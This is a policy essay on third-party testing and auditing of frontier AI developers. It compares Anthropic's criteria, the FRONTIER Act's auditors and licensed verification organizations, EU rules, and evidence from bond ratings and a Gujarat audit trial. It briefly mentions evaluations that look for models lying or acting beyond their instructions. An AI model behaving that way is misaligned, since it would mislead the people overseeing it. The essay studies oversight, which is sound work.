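# Four Criteria for an AI Testing Regime: Trust, Burden on Small Developers, Limited Scope and Shared International Standards

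## The four criteria and the parts of a testing regime

In third-party testing of artificial intelligence, someone other than the developer examines an AI model or the company that built it. Makers of food, medicines, cars and aircraft have long faced similar testing under product-safety law. Governments are now deciding which AI companies, if any, should be tested and who should test them.

An early outline of such a regime came from a company that would have to obey it. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), a post by the US developer of the Claude models, sets four criteria:

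1. Trust: testing should give people and institutions more trust in AI systems.
2. Burden: passing the tests should not be so hard that small companies end up at a disadvantage.
3. Scope: only a narrow set of the largest, most computationally intensive systems should face the tests, and the vast majority of AI systems should fall outside.
4. Coordination: countries should be able to work together through shared standards and mutual recognition agreements, under which each accepts the others' tests or certificates without repeating them.

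The post adds two ingredients: effective, broadly trusted tests of how a system behaves and how people might misuse it, and legitimate third parties who can run those tests and audit the companies' own testing. Both serve the trust criterion. The remaining criteria mostly limit how burdensome the regime is, how much it covers, and how often a developer must repeat it in another country.

Anthropic has a stake in the testing regime and partly admits it. It concedes that it is not impartial about rules for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, because it mainly sells proprietary systems. It also argues that independent testing capacity reduces regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape rules to their own advantage. That may be right, but a large developer would have reason to argue this even if it were wrong.

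The argument for a separate testing regime is that the largest models are general-purpose. Most safety rules cover products with a known use, but Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have no single use, and Anthropic calls such systems "everything machines". The same model might be used in a tutoring app, a coding tool and a hospital's note-taking software, and each product inherits some of the model's abilities and faults. A medical regulator could test the note-taking software thoroughly without ever testing the model's ability to break into computers. Anthropic therefore wants the model itself to be tested, in addition to the rules for each sector.

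Generality also makes the tests harder to design. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit, notes that assessors struggle to predict how people will use or misuse a system in each setting, and that experts agree little on the key risks.

### Evaluations, audits and FLOP

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some evaluations measure ability in areas such as hacking or biology, while others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked the model to do.

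An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. If a developer claims that its model refuses to help with bioweapons, an evaluator would try to make it help. An auditor might also read the developer's test records, check whether the model tested was the one on sale, and ask who had the authority to stop the release. However, Bogen (2025) notes in *Assessing AI* that people often use "audit", "evaluation", "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults) and "assurance" interchangeably.

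Developers sometimes hire outside testers because they lack the expertise or staff for part of their own testing, not to have their claims checked. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, lists this as one function of outside testing and calls it "supplementation." This can make a model safer without giving the public a new reason to trust the developer.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. This cutoff moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, which makes it awkward to use in a statute. Lawmakers have preferred a numerical threshold that developers can calculate from their own training plans.

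That number is training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which is a speed, but policy documents mix the two.) A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

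training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, FLOP. This is just below 10²⁵ FLOP, one of the proposed compute thresholds.

### Burden and scope are different things

The burden criterion concerns how many tests there are, what they cost and how long they delay a release, while the scope criterion concerns who has to take them. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Anthropic uses the word "scoped" when it states the burden criterion.

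A law that required every app developer to run a cheap automated check would be broad in scope but place little burden on each developer. A law that required a year of expert testing for each model above a very high compute threshold would cover few developers but burden them heavily. Most small companies would be unaffected by the second law, but a young company whose first large model crossed the threshold would have to pay for the same testing as Google.

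A narrow scope protects most small companies by leaving them out, but it doesn't help a small company that trains a large model. Anthropic's 2024 approach to that case was to have few mandatory tests and to start with a fast automated screen, using experts only where the screen found trouble. Later laws and proposals also exempt companies by size. Such exemptions reduce the burden on small companies by narrowing the scope, so a lawmaker can claim to have met the burden criterion without making any test cheaper.

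### From "minimal viable policy" to binding duties

Anthropic's view of how much legislation the criteria require has changed. In 2024 it asked for a "minimal viable policy" because it assumed that regulation burdens enforcers as well as regulated firms, and that rules are hard to remove once passed. Companies would do practice runs of the tests, and governments would fund testing bodies such as NIST, the US standards agency. Legislators would mandate a small set of tests where industry had poor incentives to police itself. Anthropic expected the law to eventually require some form of third-party testing, but thought it was unclear which standards would work.

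Anthropic (2025) then endorsed SB 53, which was still a California bill. The company listed the bill's main duties: large developers would publish safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers, and pay penalties for breaking their own commitments. The list does not include outside testers. Anthropic liked the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, California's attempt the year before. It also gave a new reason for making the duties compulsory, arguing that without minimum legal requirements, laboratories under competitive pressure would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

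By June 2026, Anthropic no longer considered disclosure enough. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes requiring covered developers (the companies a testing rule applies to) to test their models for a fixed list of catastrophic risks, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, starting within six months of enactment. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with global revenue. Anthropic also opposes letting federal law displace state law (preemption) unless Congress enacts a regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

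Anthropic had forecast legally required testing in 2024, so the move to binding duties changes the timing and details more than the principle, though some of the details matter a good deal. The 2024 post named election integrity, harmful discrimination and national-security misuse as things to test for. The 2026 duties concern biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up those three. They leave out elections and discrimination, so the binding version is narrower than the voluntary one.

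The independent evaluator's role has also changed. Under the 2026 proposal, the developer runs the required evaluations, and the evaluator examines the models and reviews the developer's risk report. This is closer to an audit than to the third-party testing named in the 2024 paper's title. The developer duties, which Anthropic wrote mainly for the US federal government, include no provision for mutual recognition, one of the original four criteria.

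### A regime from start to finish

The 2026 framework is detailed enough to serve as a worked example of how a testing regime works, from deciding whether a company must take part to deciding what happens to its model.

A testing regime begins with a rule that sets what it covers. Anthropic would base this rule on training compute combined with revenue or research spending, and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. A badly drawn rule can make the rest of the regime ineffective. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully.

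Next, someone has to choose the evaluator. The 2024 post predicted a mixture of private firms, universities and government agencies, and mentioned in a footnote "regulatory markets", where developers buy testing services from competing providers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) develops this idea to address two problems: legislatures are slow to turn legal requirements into technical ones, and if industry writes the technical standards, private actors end up making value judgements that belong to the public. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.) California has begun to develop a supply of evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law that sets standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*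 (2026). The article also reports concern about evaluators signing contracts with the companies they evaluate.

The evaluator then needs access, and Anthropic would grant the unredacted risk report and system cards (the documents that describe a model's test results and limits), use of the most capable models, and reasonable answers to questions. Brundage and colleagues also want access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance files and interviews with staff, with more access for audits meant to give more confidence. They grade that confidence in four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is the best of current practice, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company. They say nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4.

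What a test involves depends on what the regime is meant to establish. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed by an advocate of independent verification organizations, compares verification to a crash test of the product rather than an audit of whether a laboratory kept its word. A crash test needs a pass mark, and under the federal plan the op-ed supports, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would set the acceptable level of risk together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator judges whether the developer's account of the risk holds up, without a numerical pass mark.

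Anthropic would then have the evaluator publish a review covering the rigour of the developer's risk report, the fairness of its redactions and any disagreement with its main claims. Evaluators would have to protect trade secrets and security-sensitive details but could otherwise publish what they liked. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post on New York's frontier AI law, argues for a narrower rule that seems hard to oppose: a confidentiality agreement between developer and assessor should never keep findings from the regulator.

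The framework is least settled on its last part, the consequences, for which Anthropic offers several options. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to deploy further covered models until it corrects a violation, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. One proposed safeguard would let the agency act only on listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Those violations would include events such as a missing report, the use of an evaluator that is unqualified or has a conflict of interest, or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a deployed model poses a significant risk of catastrophe. Under that option, a competent but lenient evaluator could leave the agency with no grounds to act, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal.

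Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that testing achieves much without this last step. She said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless other tools back them up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

### Two other lists

Brundage and colleagues propose eight design principles for audits of frontier developers:

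- a scope of four risk categories: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI
- a view of the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally
- stated levels of assurance
- deep and secure access
- continuous monitoring, with findings that lapse when their assumptions fail
- independent experts
- rigorous methods
- clear reporting

Trust is the purpose of the whole proposal, and independence and rigour correspond roughly to Anthropic's two ingredients of 2024. The proposal meets the criterion of limited scope in part, since it covers only frontier developers, with AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, but it covers a wide range of harms. None of the eight principles addresses the burden on small developers or recognition between countries.

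Anthropic's four criteria have equally large gaps. They don't cover evaluators' access, monitoring after release, a company's internal use of its models or how much confidence a result deserves. A regime could satisfy all four on paper while the evaluator saw only what the developer chose to show. The two lists differ partly because Anthropic was describing a law, while Brundage and colleagues were describing an audit. Interests probably play a part too, since several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and people who do audits have less reason to dwell on what audits cost.

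The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) published eight factors for effective assessment in September 2026, and its concern is the people AI systems affect. CDT warns that a poorly built assessment system could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Broadband Breakfast reports that CDT also warns about capture and "regulatory moats". This is Anthropic's burden criterion in terms of competition policy, since costly rules keep rivals out.

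The Center favors a broader scope. It objects that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Anthropic's 2026 list of risks fits that description, but its 2024 list did not. The objection doesn't settle whether only the largest models should be tested, because a law can apply to a few companies and still cover many kinds of harm.

### The laws and proposals

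Six instruments come up throughout the debate over these criteria. Their status in late 2026 is as follows.

- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.
- California SB 53, the bill Anthropic endorsed, is now law and makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
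- New York's RAISE Act is a similar state law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Mondaq (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.
- Illinois SB 315 is that state's frontier AI measure; the Washington Examiner op-ed counts Illinois with California and New York as states whose transparency laws make developers disclose how they handle catastrophic risk.
- The FRONTIER Act is a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, not yet law, that would embed outside evaluators in frontier laboratories; OpenAI supports it, Broadband Breakfast reports.
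- The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary document that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. It includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator and, as NPR reports, signalled no government regulation for now.

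## Who tests, who pays and what the tester may see

Different groups want different things from a test of an AI model. Brundage and colleagues say that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need a reliable way to check that a developer's promised safeguards exist. A hospital buying note-taking software wants to know how often the model invents symptoms. An insurer wants enough information to price the risk, and without it may exclude AI from its policies. A government wants to know whether the model could help someone build a weapon, and has classified information that helps it judge this. Most members of the public will never read a test report, but will hear whether somebody independent has checked the model.

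Politicians tend to appeal to the last group. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act bill, argued that Americans deserve confidence that developers are building the most powerful models responsibly, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-sponsor. But confidence can rise without any improvement in the models. A developer deserves it only if its safeguards work and its statements are true. A good testing regime should therefore lower trust in a developer with poor safeguards. Anthropic's criterion, that testing should increase trust, does not cover this case. Brundage and colleagues aim for confidence that people can justify, even if they start out strongly sceptical of AI companies.

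### Surveys and labels

Trust in AI is fairly low. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. In the same group's 2023 survey of about 17,000 people in 17 countries, three-quarters said checks such as accuracy monitoring and independent review would make them more willing to trust an AI system. In a survey of about 3,100 US adults by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (2025), about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI for safety.

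Respondents risked nothing by giving these answers, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would do. Scharowski and colleagues came closer to measuring this in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), which combined 12 interviews with a representative survey of 302 people. Labels telling people that an AI system had passed an audit raised trust and willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system worked.

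The participants reacted to a label and had no way to judge the audit behind it. A label from a lax certifier might well have raised their trust just as much. If so, we can't rely on the public to punish bad audits, and the rules about evaluators have to do it instead. Today the developer usually holds the four powers that matter most: it picks the evaluator, pays the evaluator, decides what the evaluator sees and controls what the evaluator publishes.

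### Choosing the evaluator

When outside testers see non-public information, it is usually under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of this testing. Developers can also look for a lenient evaluator, which is often called evaluator shopping.

Shopping works even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer's safeguards are inadequate, and any one evaluator has a 20% chance of missing the problem. With a single assigned evaluator, the developer passes 20% of the time. If it can approach several and keep only a favourable report, its chance of passing with *k* evaluators is:

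1 − 0.8^*k*

That comes to about 49% with three evaluators and 67% with five. The formula holds only if evaluators make mistakes independently. Evaluators who use the same methods tend to miss the same things, so a developer gains less by shopping among them.

The most direct remedy would be for a regulator to assign evaluators, either at random or by matching their skills to the model, rather than let developers choose them. A milder rule would make developers disclose every evaluator they approached and every engagement that ended early, so that discarding a bad report would leave a record. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement for the same purpose.

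Licensing keeps out evaluators who lack the skills or have obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer can still choose the most lenient licensed evaluator.

### Paying the evaluator

An evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient with the client. Bond ratings offer evidence of this effect. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged only investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than Standard & Poor's. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

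A common safeguard bans fees that depend on the result. This stops developers from paying more for a favorable finding, but evaluators may still hope for repeat business. Pooled funding goes further. Developers pay into a common fund, which pays the evaluator a set fee regardless of the findings. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

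Evaluators' careers can also give them a financial interest in the result. An evaluator who hopes to join a laboratory may not want to embarrass it, and one who has just left may be reviewing a former team's work. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which Brundage and colleagues would apply to moves in both directions. US financial auditing has a narrow version under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

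Such a rule has a drawback in AI, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at frontier developers. A two-year wait would keep some of the best-qualified evaluators from doing work that few others can do, while a wait of a few months would probably change little.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on these remedies comes from a trial of pollution audits in India. Gujarat already required many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the regulator, that covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system, while the rest kept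 the old one.

The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust from chimneys), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants in the reformed system responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions concentrated among the heaviest polluters.

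The trial tested these changes as a package, so we can't tell how much each one contributed, but the bond-rating study isolates the effect of who pays. The two studies together give good reason to doubt that professional pride alone will keep evaluators honest.

The result carries over to AI better for some parts of the reform than for others. Random assignment needs a reasonably large pool of evaluators who can do the same job, which Gujarat had. If only three organisations can test a model's ability to run cyberattacks, and one of them has just hired from the developer, there is little choice left to randomise. The regulator would do better to choose an evaluator for its expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

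Pooled payment doesn't require many evaluators, and AI testing may need it more than Gujarat's factory audits did. An auditor who lost one factory could look for another, but a frontier AI evaluator has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one does it serious harm. Even an evaluator that takes no fee depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model.

Repeat measurements can help check some AI evaluations. A chimney's emissions change from hour to hour, but a developer can save a copy of a model and let a second evaluator run the same test on it. This would catch an evaluator who misreported a result, though it wouldn't show whether the test measured the right thing. It also wouldn't help much with a judgement such as "this company's safety framework is adequate", because no instrument can measure the correct answer.

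The fall in pollution is the hardest result to apply to AI. A regulator could punish factories for exceeding a legal limit. An accurate report on an AI developer may change its behavior much less if no comparable limit exists.

### What the evaluator may see

An evaluator with the same access as an ordinary customer can show that a model does something dangerous, but will struggle to show that the developer tested it properly, because public documents rarely give enough detail. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders often can't tell whether a company softened or withheld its negative findings.

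Their four AI Assurance Levels tie the confidence an audit can give to the access behind it:

- **AAL-1**, today's best practice, lets the auditor speak mainly about the properties of a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. The auditor also looks at risks across the company, including how it makes safety decisions.
- **AAL-3** requires the auditor to take still less for granted, across the full range of relevant systems and processes.
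- **AAL-4** requires enough evidence to rule out deception by the company on any point that matters.

The top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and developers to fund research into achieving them at a reasonable cost, followed by early pilots at the companies closest to the state of the art.

AAL-4 is so demanding because it requires the auditor to rule out deception. Suppose an auditor has tested a model and found it safe. The auditor must also know that customers use the same model, that the test records are complete and that the company isn't using an undeclared model internally. Most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

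Records of computing power could help an auditor detect the undeclared model. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, performs about 10²⁶ operations in a month. If the company's declared projects account for 90% of that, the remaining 10²⁵ operations are slightly more than it takes to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The auditor would therefore need records that track computing power to within a few per cent and that the company couldn't alter, which ordinary bookkeeping isn't designed to provide.

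Developers have good reasons to limit access too. A leaked model, or a detailed account of its weaknesses, could be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share. Summaries protect secrets well, but the auditor has to trust them, and so has to know who controls the AI that writes them.

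Employees can fill some of the gaps because they know which records exist. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations of the new regime. That seems a serious omission while audits still depend so heavily on what companies choose to hand over.

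### Publishing the findings

A developer that controls publication can release favorable reports and withhold unfavorable ones. Readers then learn little even from an honest report, because they don't know how many others exist. The simplest remedy is to give the evaluator the right to publish, with redactions allowed only on listed grounds such as trade secrets or security.

A second remedy is to send the report to the regulator and the developer at the same time. A developer that sees it first can press for changes before anyone else knows what the original contained. If the regulator has the original too, it can see any later changes. Developers still need a chance to correct factual errors, and Brundage and colleagues would give them a structured way to do so without letting them influence the conclusions. They would also send the full report to the company's board and, in some cases,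 to regulators, and give the public a redacted version.

### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed evaluator rules of any of the proposals. The bill sets up one check for "large" developers and a separate, stricter one for "very large" developers, who face both.

Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its own published safety framework, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer could choose its auditor and would pay it, but payment couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no licence.

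The auditor would get timely access to all records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer could restrict copying and note-taking, and could require the auditor to read material on the developer's premises. The developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The July text is inconsistent about what the Commerce Department receives. Under one clause the department would get a redacted report, but under another developers would have to send it an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

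The second, much more ambitious check would require a very large developer to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) for continuing assessment. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences, with advice from expert panels. Each applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would prescribe corrections and how its methods would keep up with the technology. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry.

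The IVO would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, which is harder than judging whether the company followed its own rules. The bill defines mitigation as adequate if it makes a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private organisation would therefore have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of mass death. Two competent IVOs could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the mitigation is adequate, so a developer that can choose between them has an incentive to pick the more lenient one.

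The IVO would report at least every six months and could decide to report more often. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

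The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work.
- A change compromised its independence from the industry.
- A model it had verified fell short of acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.
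- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- It failed to meet its other legal obligations.

The fourth ground is the most interesting because it makes the evaluator's business depend on what happens after the assessment. An IVO may lose that business if it overlooks a problem, but is protected if it reports it. This discourages leniency, much as accuracy bonuses did in Gujarat. But a missed catastrophic risk may not become apparent for years, if ever, while the developer can decline to renew the contract next year.

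The licence is also almost the only check on IVOs, because the bill makes them immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, unless someone can prove by clear and convincing evidence that an IVO's wilful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. The immunity should encourage organisations to enter the market, since few could afford to insure against a catastrophe, but it also removes a penalty for carelessness. If the country had only two or three IVOs, an Under Secretary might hesitate to close one and leave developers with nobody to assess them.

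The section on IVOs doesn't address payment, and it leaves conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding to later regulations. It also doesn't stop developers from choosing their own IVO. But it lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, which is the closest the bill comes to Gujarat's repeat measurements. To work as it did in Gujarat, the repeat would have to be done by a different evaluator, which the bill doesn't require.

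The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the market is working, including how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence.

### Trahan's revisions and the states

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, whose main change concerns state law. The July version would have stopped states from placing new obligations on AI developers in areas that included third-party audits. The revision would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The article, published ten days after the summary, said the full text was still unpublished.

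*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosures from developers that use recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the work of building its successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it changes how developers choose or pay their evaluators.

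Preemption of state law matters for evaluators because the states are trying different rules. The July bill's preemption clause targeted the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315 in Illinois), according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. It is less clear how the clause would have affected California's newer laws on evaluators, since it concerned obligations on developers, and those laws set standards for evaluators and create a registry of them.

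As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors, as introduced, to enrol in a public registry and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A registry costs little and helps buyers check an auditor's record, but it doesn't change who pays the auditor.

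Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, according to State Representative Doug Fiefia, Utah lawmakers were considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to handle the conflict of interest when companies select and pay their own auditors. They also wanted to avoid expanding government, which makes it harder to assign evaluators or run a payment pool because someone has to administer both.

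The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act. For models that pose systemic risk, signatories agree to bring in qualified independent evaluators alongside their own testers. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, finds nobody qualified.

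The table compares the rules.

| Rule | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator may see | How findings come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | Records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Unredacted records, staff and systems; the report must describe any material limits | The IVO reports to government and developer together; the developer publishes a redacted copy |
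| Anthropic's 2026 framework | The developer, from qualified evaluators | The unredacted risk report, system cards and most capable models | The evaluator publishes its own review |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | Access and information adequate for the evaluation | External reports go to the EU's AI Office with the developer's own report |

In every row, the developer chooses the evaluator. Nobody has adopted the first half of the Gujarat reform, although the evidence of a problem is strongest there. The rules do more about access and publication. Anthropic's framework gives the evaluator the strongest right to publish, while the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO the broadest access and lets officials challenge redactions they consider excessive.

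The American and European rules both allow for a shortage of evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO requirement would begin no sooner than a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on the work. Without such an IVO, very large developers would face only the annual audit. The EU code excuses a developer that has looked for an evaluator and found none. Both provisions are sensible, since developers can't hire evaluators who don't exist, but they make the rest of the regime depend on the supply of evaluators.

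### Private evaluators or government testers

Much of this trouble arises because developers hire private evaluators. A government agency could do the testing with its own budget, so it wouldn't depend on developers for repeat business. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons, and a legislature can give them the power to demand access. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and has argued that third-party audits alone are not enough, according to amuse's opinion newsletter *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, which is wary of both approaches.

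The EU already has some of that power. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the developer for the necessary access.

US government testing is weaker. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 to set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but the reviews are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A government tester that needs the developer's permission is in much the same position as a private one, although it doesn't depend on the developer's fee.

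Money and staff are the next difficulty. A draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released that June would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law and authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is a substantial sum for a testing body, but every company that would need an IVO under the July bill has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years, more than thirty times the draft's three-year total.

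The Center also shows how exposed a government tester can be to politics. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. FedScoop notes that Congress had never formally authorised it. There would be little in law to stop an administration from pressing such a body for friendlier results or ending its testing altogether.

Supporters of private evaluators think competition would solve the problem of expertise. The nonprofit Fathom (2026), which developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that competition would push licensed evaluators to keep improving their methods. The government would set a single public standard and revoke the licences of evaluators whose work failed in practice. This avoids writing today's tests into law. Brundage and colleagues also favour private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone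 have enough expertise and can move quickly enough. They would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

The competition argument depends on what evaluators compete over. If developers choose their evaluators, the evaluators may compete to be quick, cheap and agreeable as well as accurate. Licensing limits this if the licensing body can tell good work from bad. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, made the related point that lawmakers first need to define what an audit measures and the standard it applies. Without those definitions, an official has little basis for revoking a licence.

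The newsletter by amuse raises the opposite worry, that very few organisations will qualify as assessors. Developers would then wait in a queue, and a handful of private assessors could decide who gets to compete. Government testing might not shorten the queue, since agencies would recruit from the same small group of experts.

Private and public testing can also work together, along the lines of the Gujarat trial, in which private auditors did the routine measurements and someone else repeated a sample of them. A government body with a modest budget couldn't assess every frontier developer in full, but it could rerun a random selection of the private evaluators' tests on saved copies of the models. The regulator could use the results when renewing licences. This would cost far less than full government testing, but developers would have to keep the copies and provide access, which the voluntary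 federal reviews can't compel them to do.

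## What a test result can show

Even if a regulator assigns evaluators at random, pays them from a common fund and lets them publish freely, they can still run bad tests. If a test result doesn't reflect the danger a model poses, reporting it honestly gives nobody a reason to trust the model.

Anthropic warned in its 2024 post that a test that is easy to run but measures safety badly might achieve nothing of substance. Such a test could also do harm, because developers would advertise that they had passed, and the experiment with certification labels suggests that many people would believe them.

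### Measuring the right thing

Construct validity is how well a test measures what its designers care about. Suppose an evaluator tests for bioweapons risk with multiple-choice biology questions. A high score shows that the model can supply many facts, some of which are in any university library. The danger depends on whether the model helps someone get further toward making a weapon, including in the laboratory, than they would without it. A more valid but much slower test would give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each group got.

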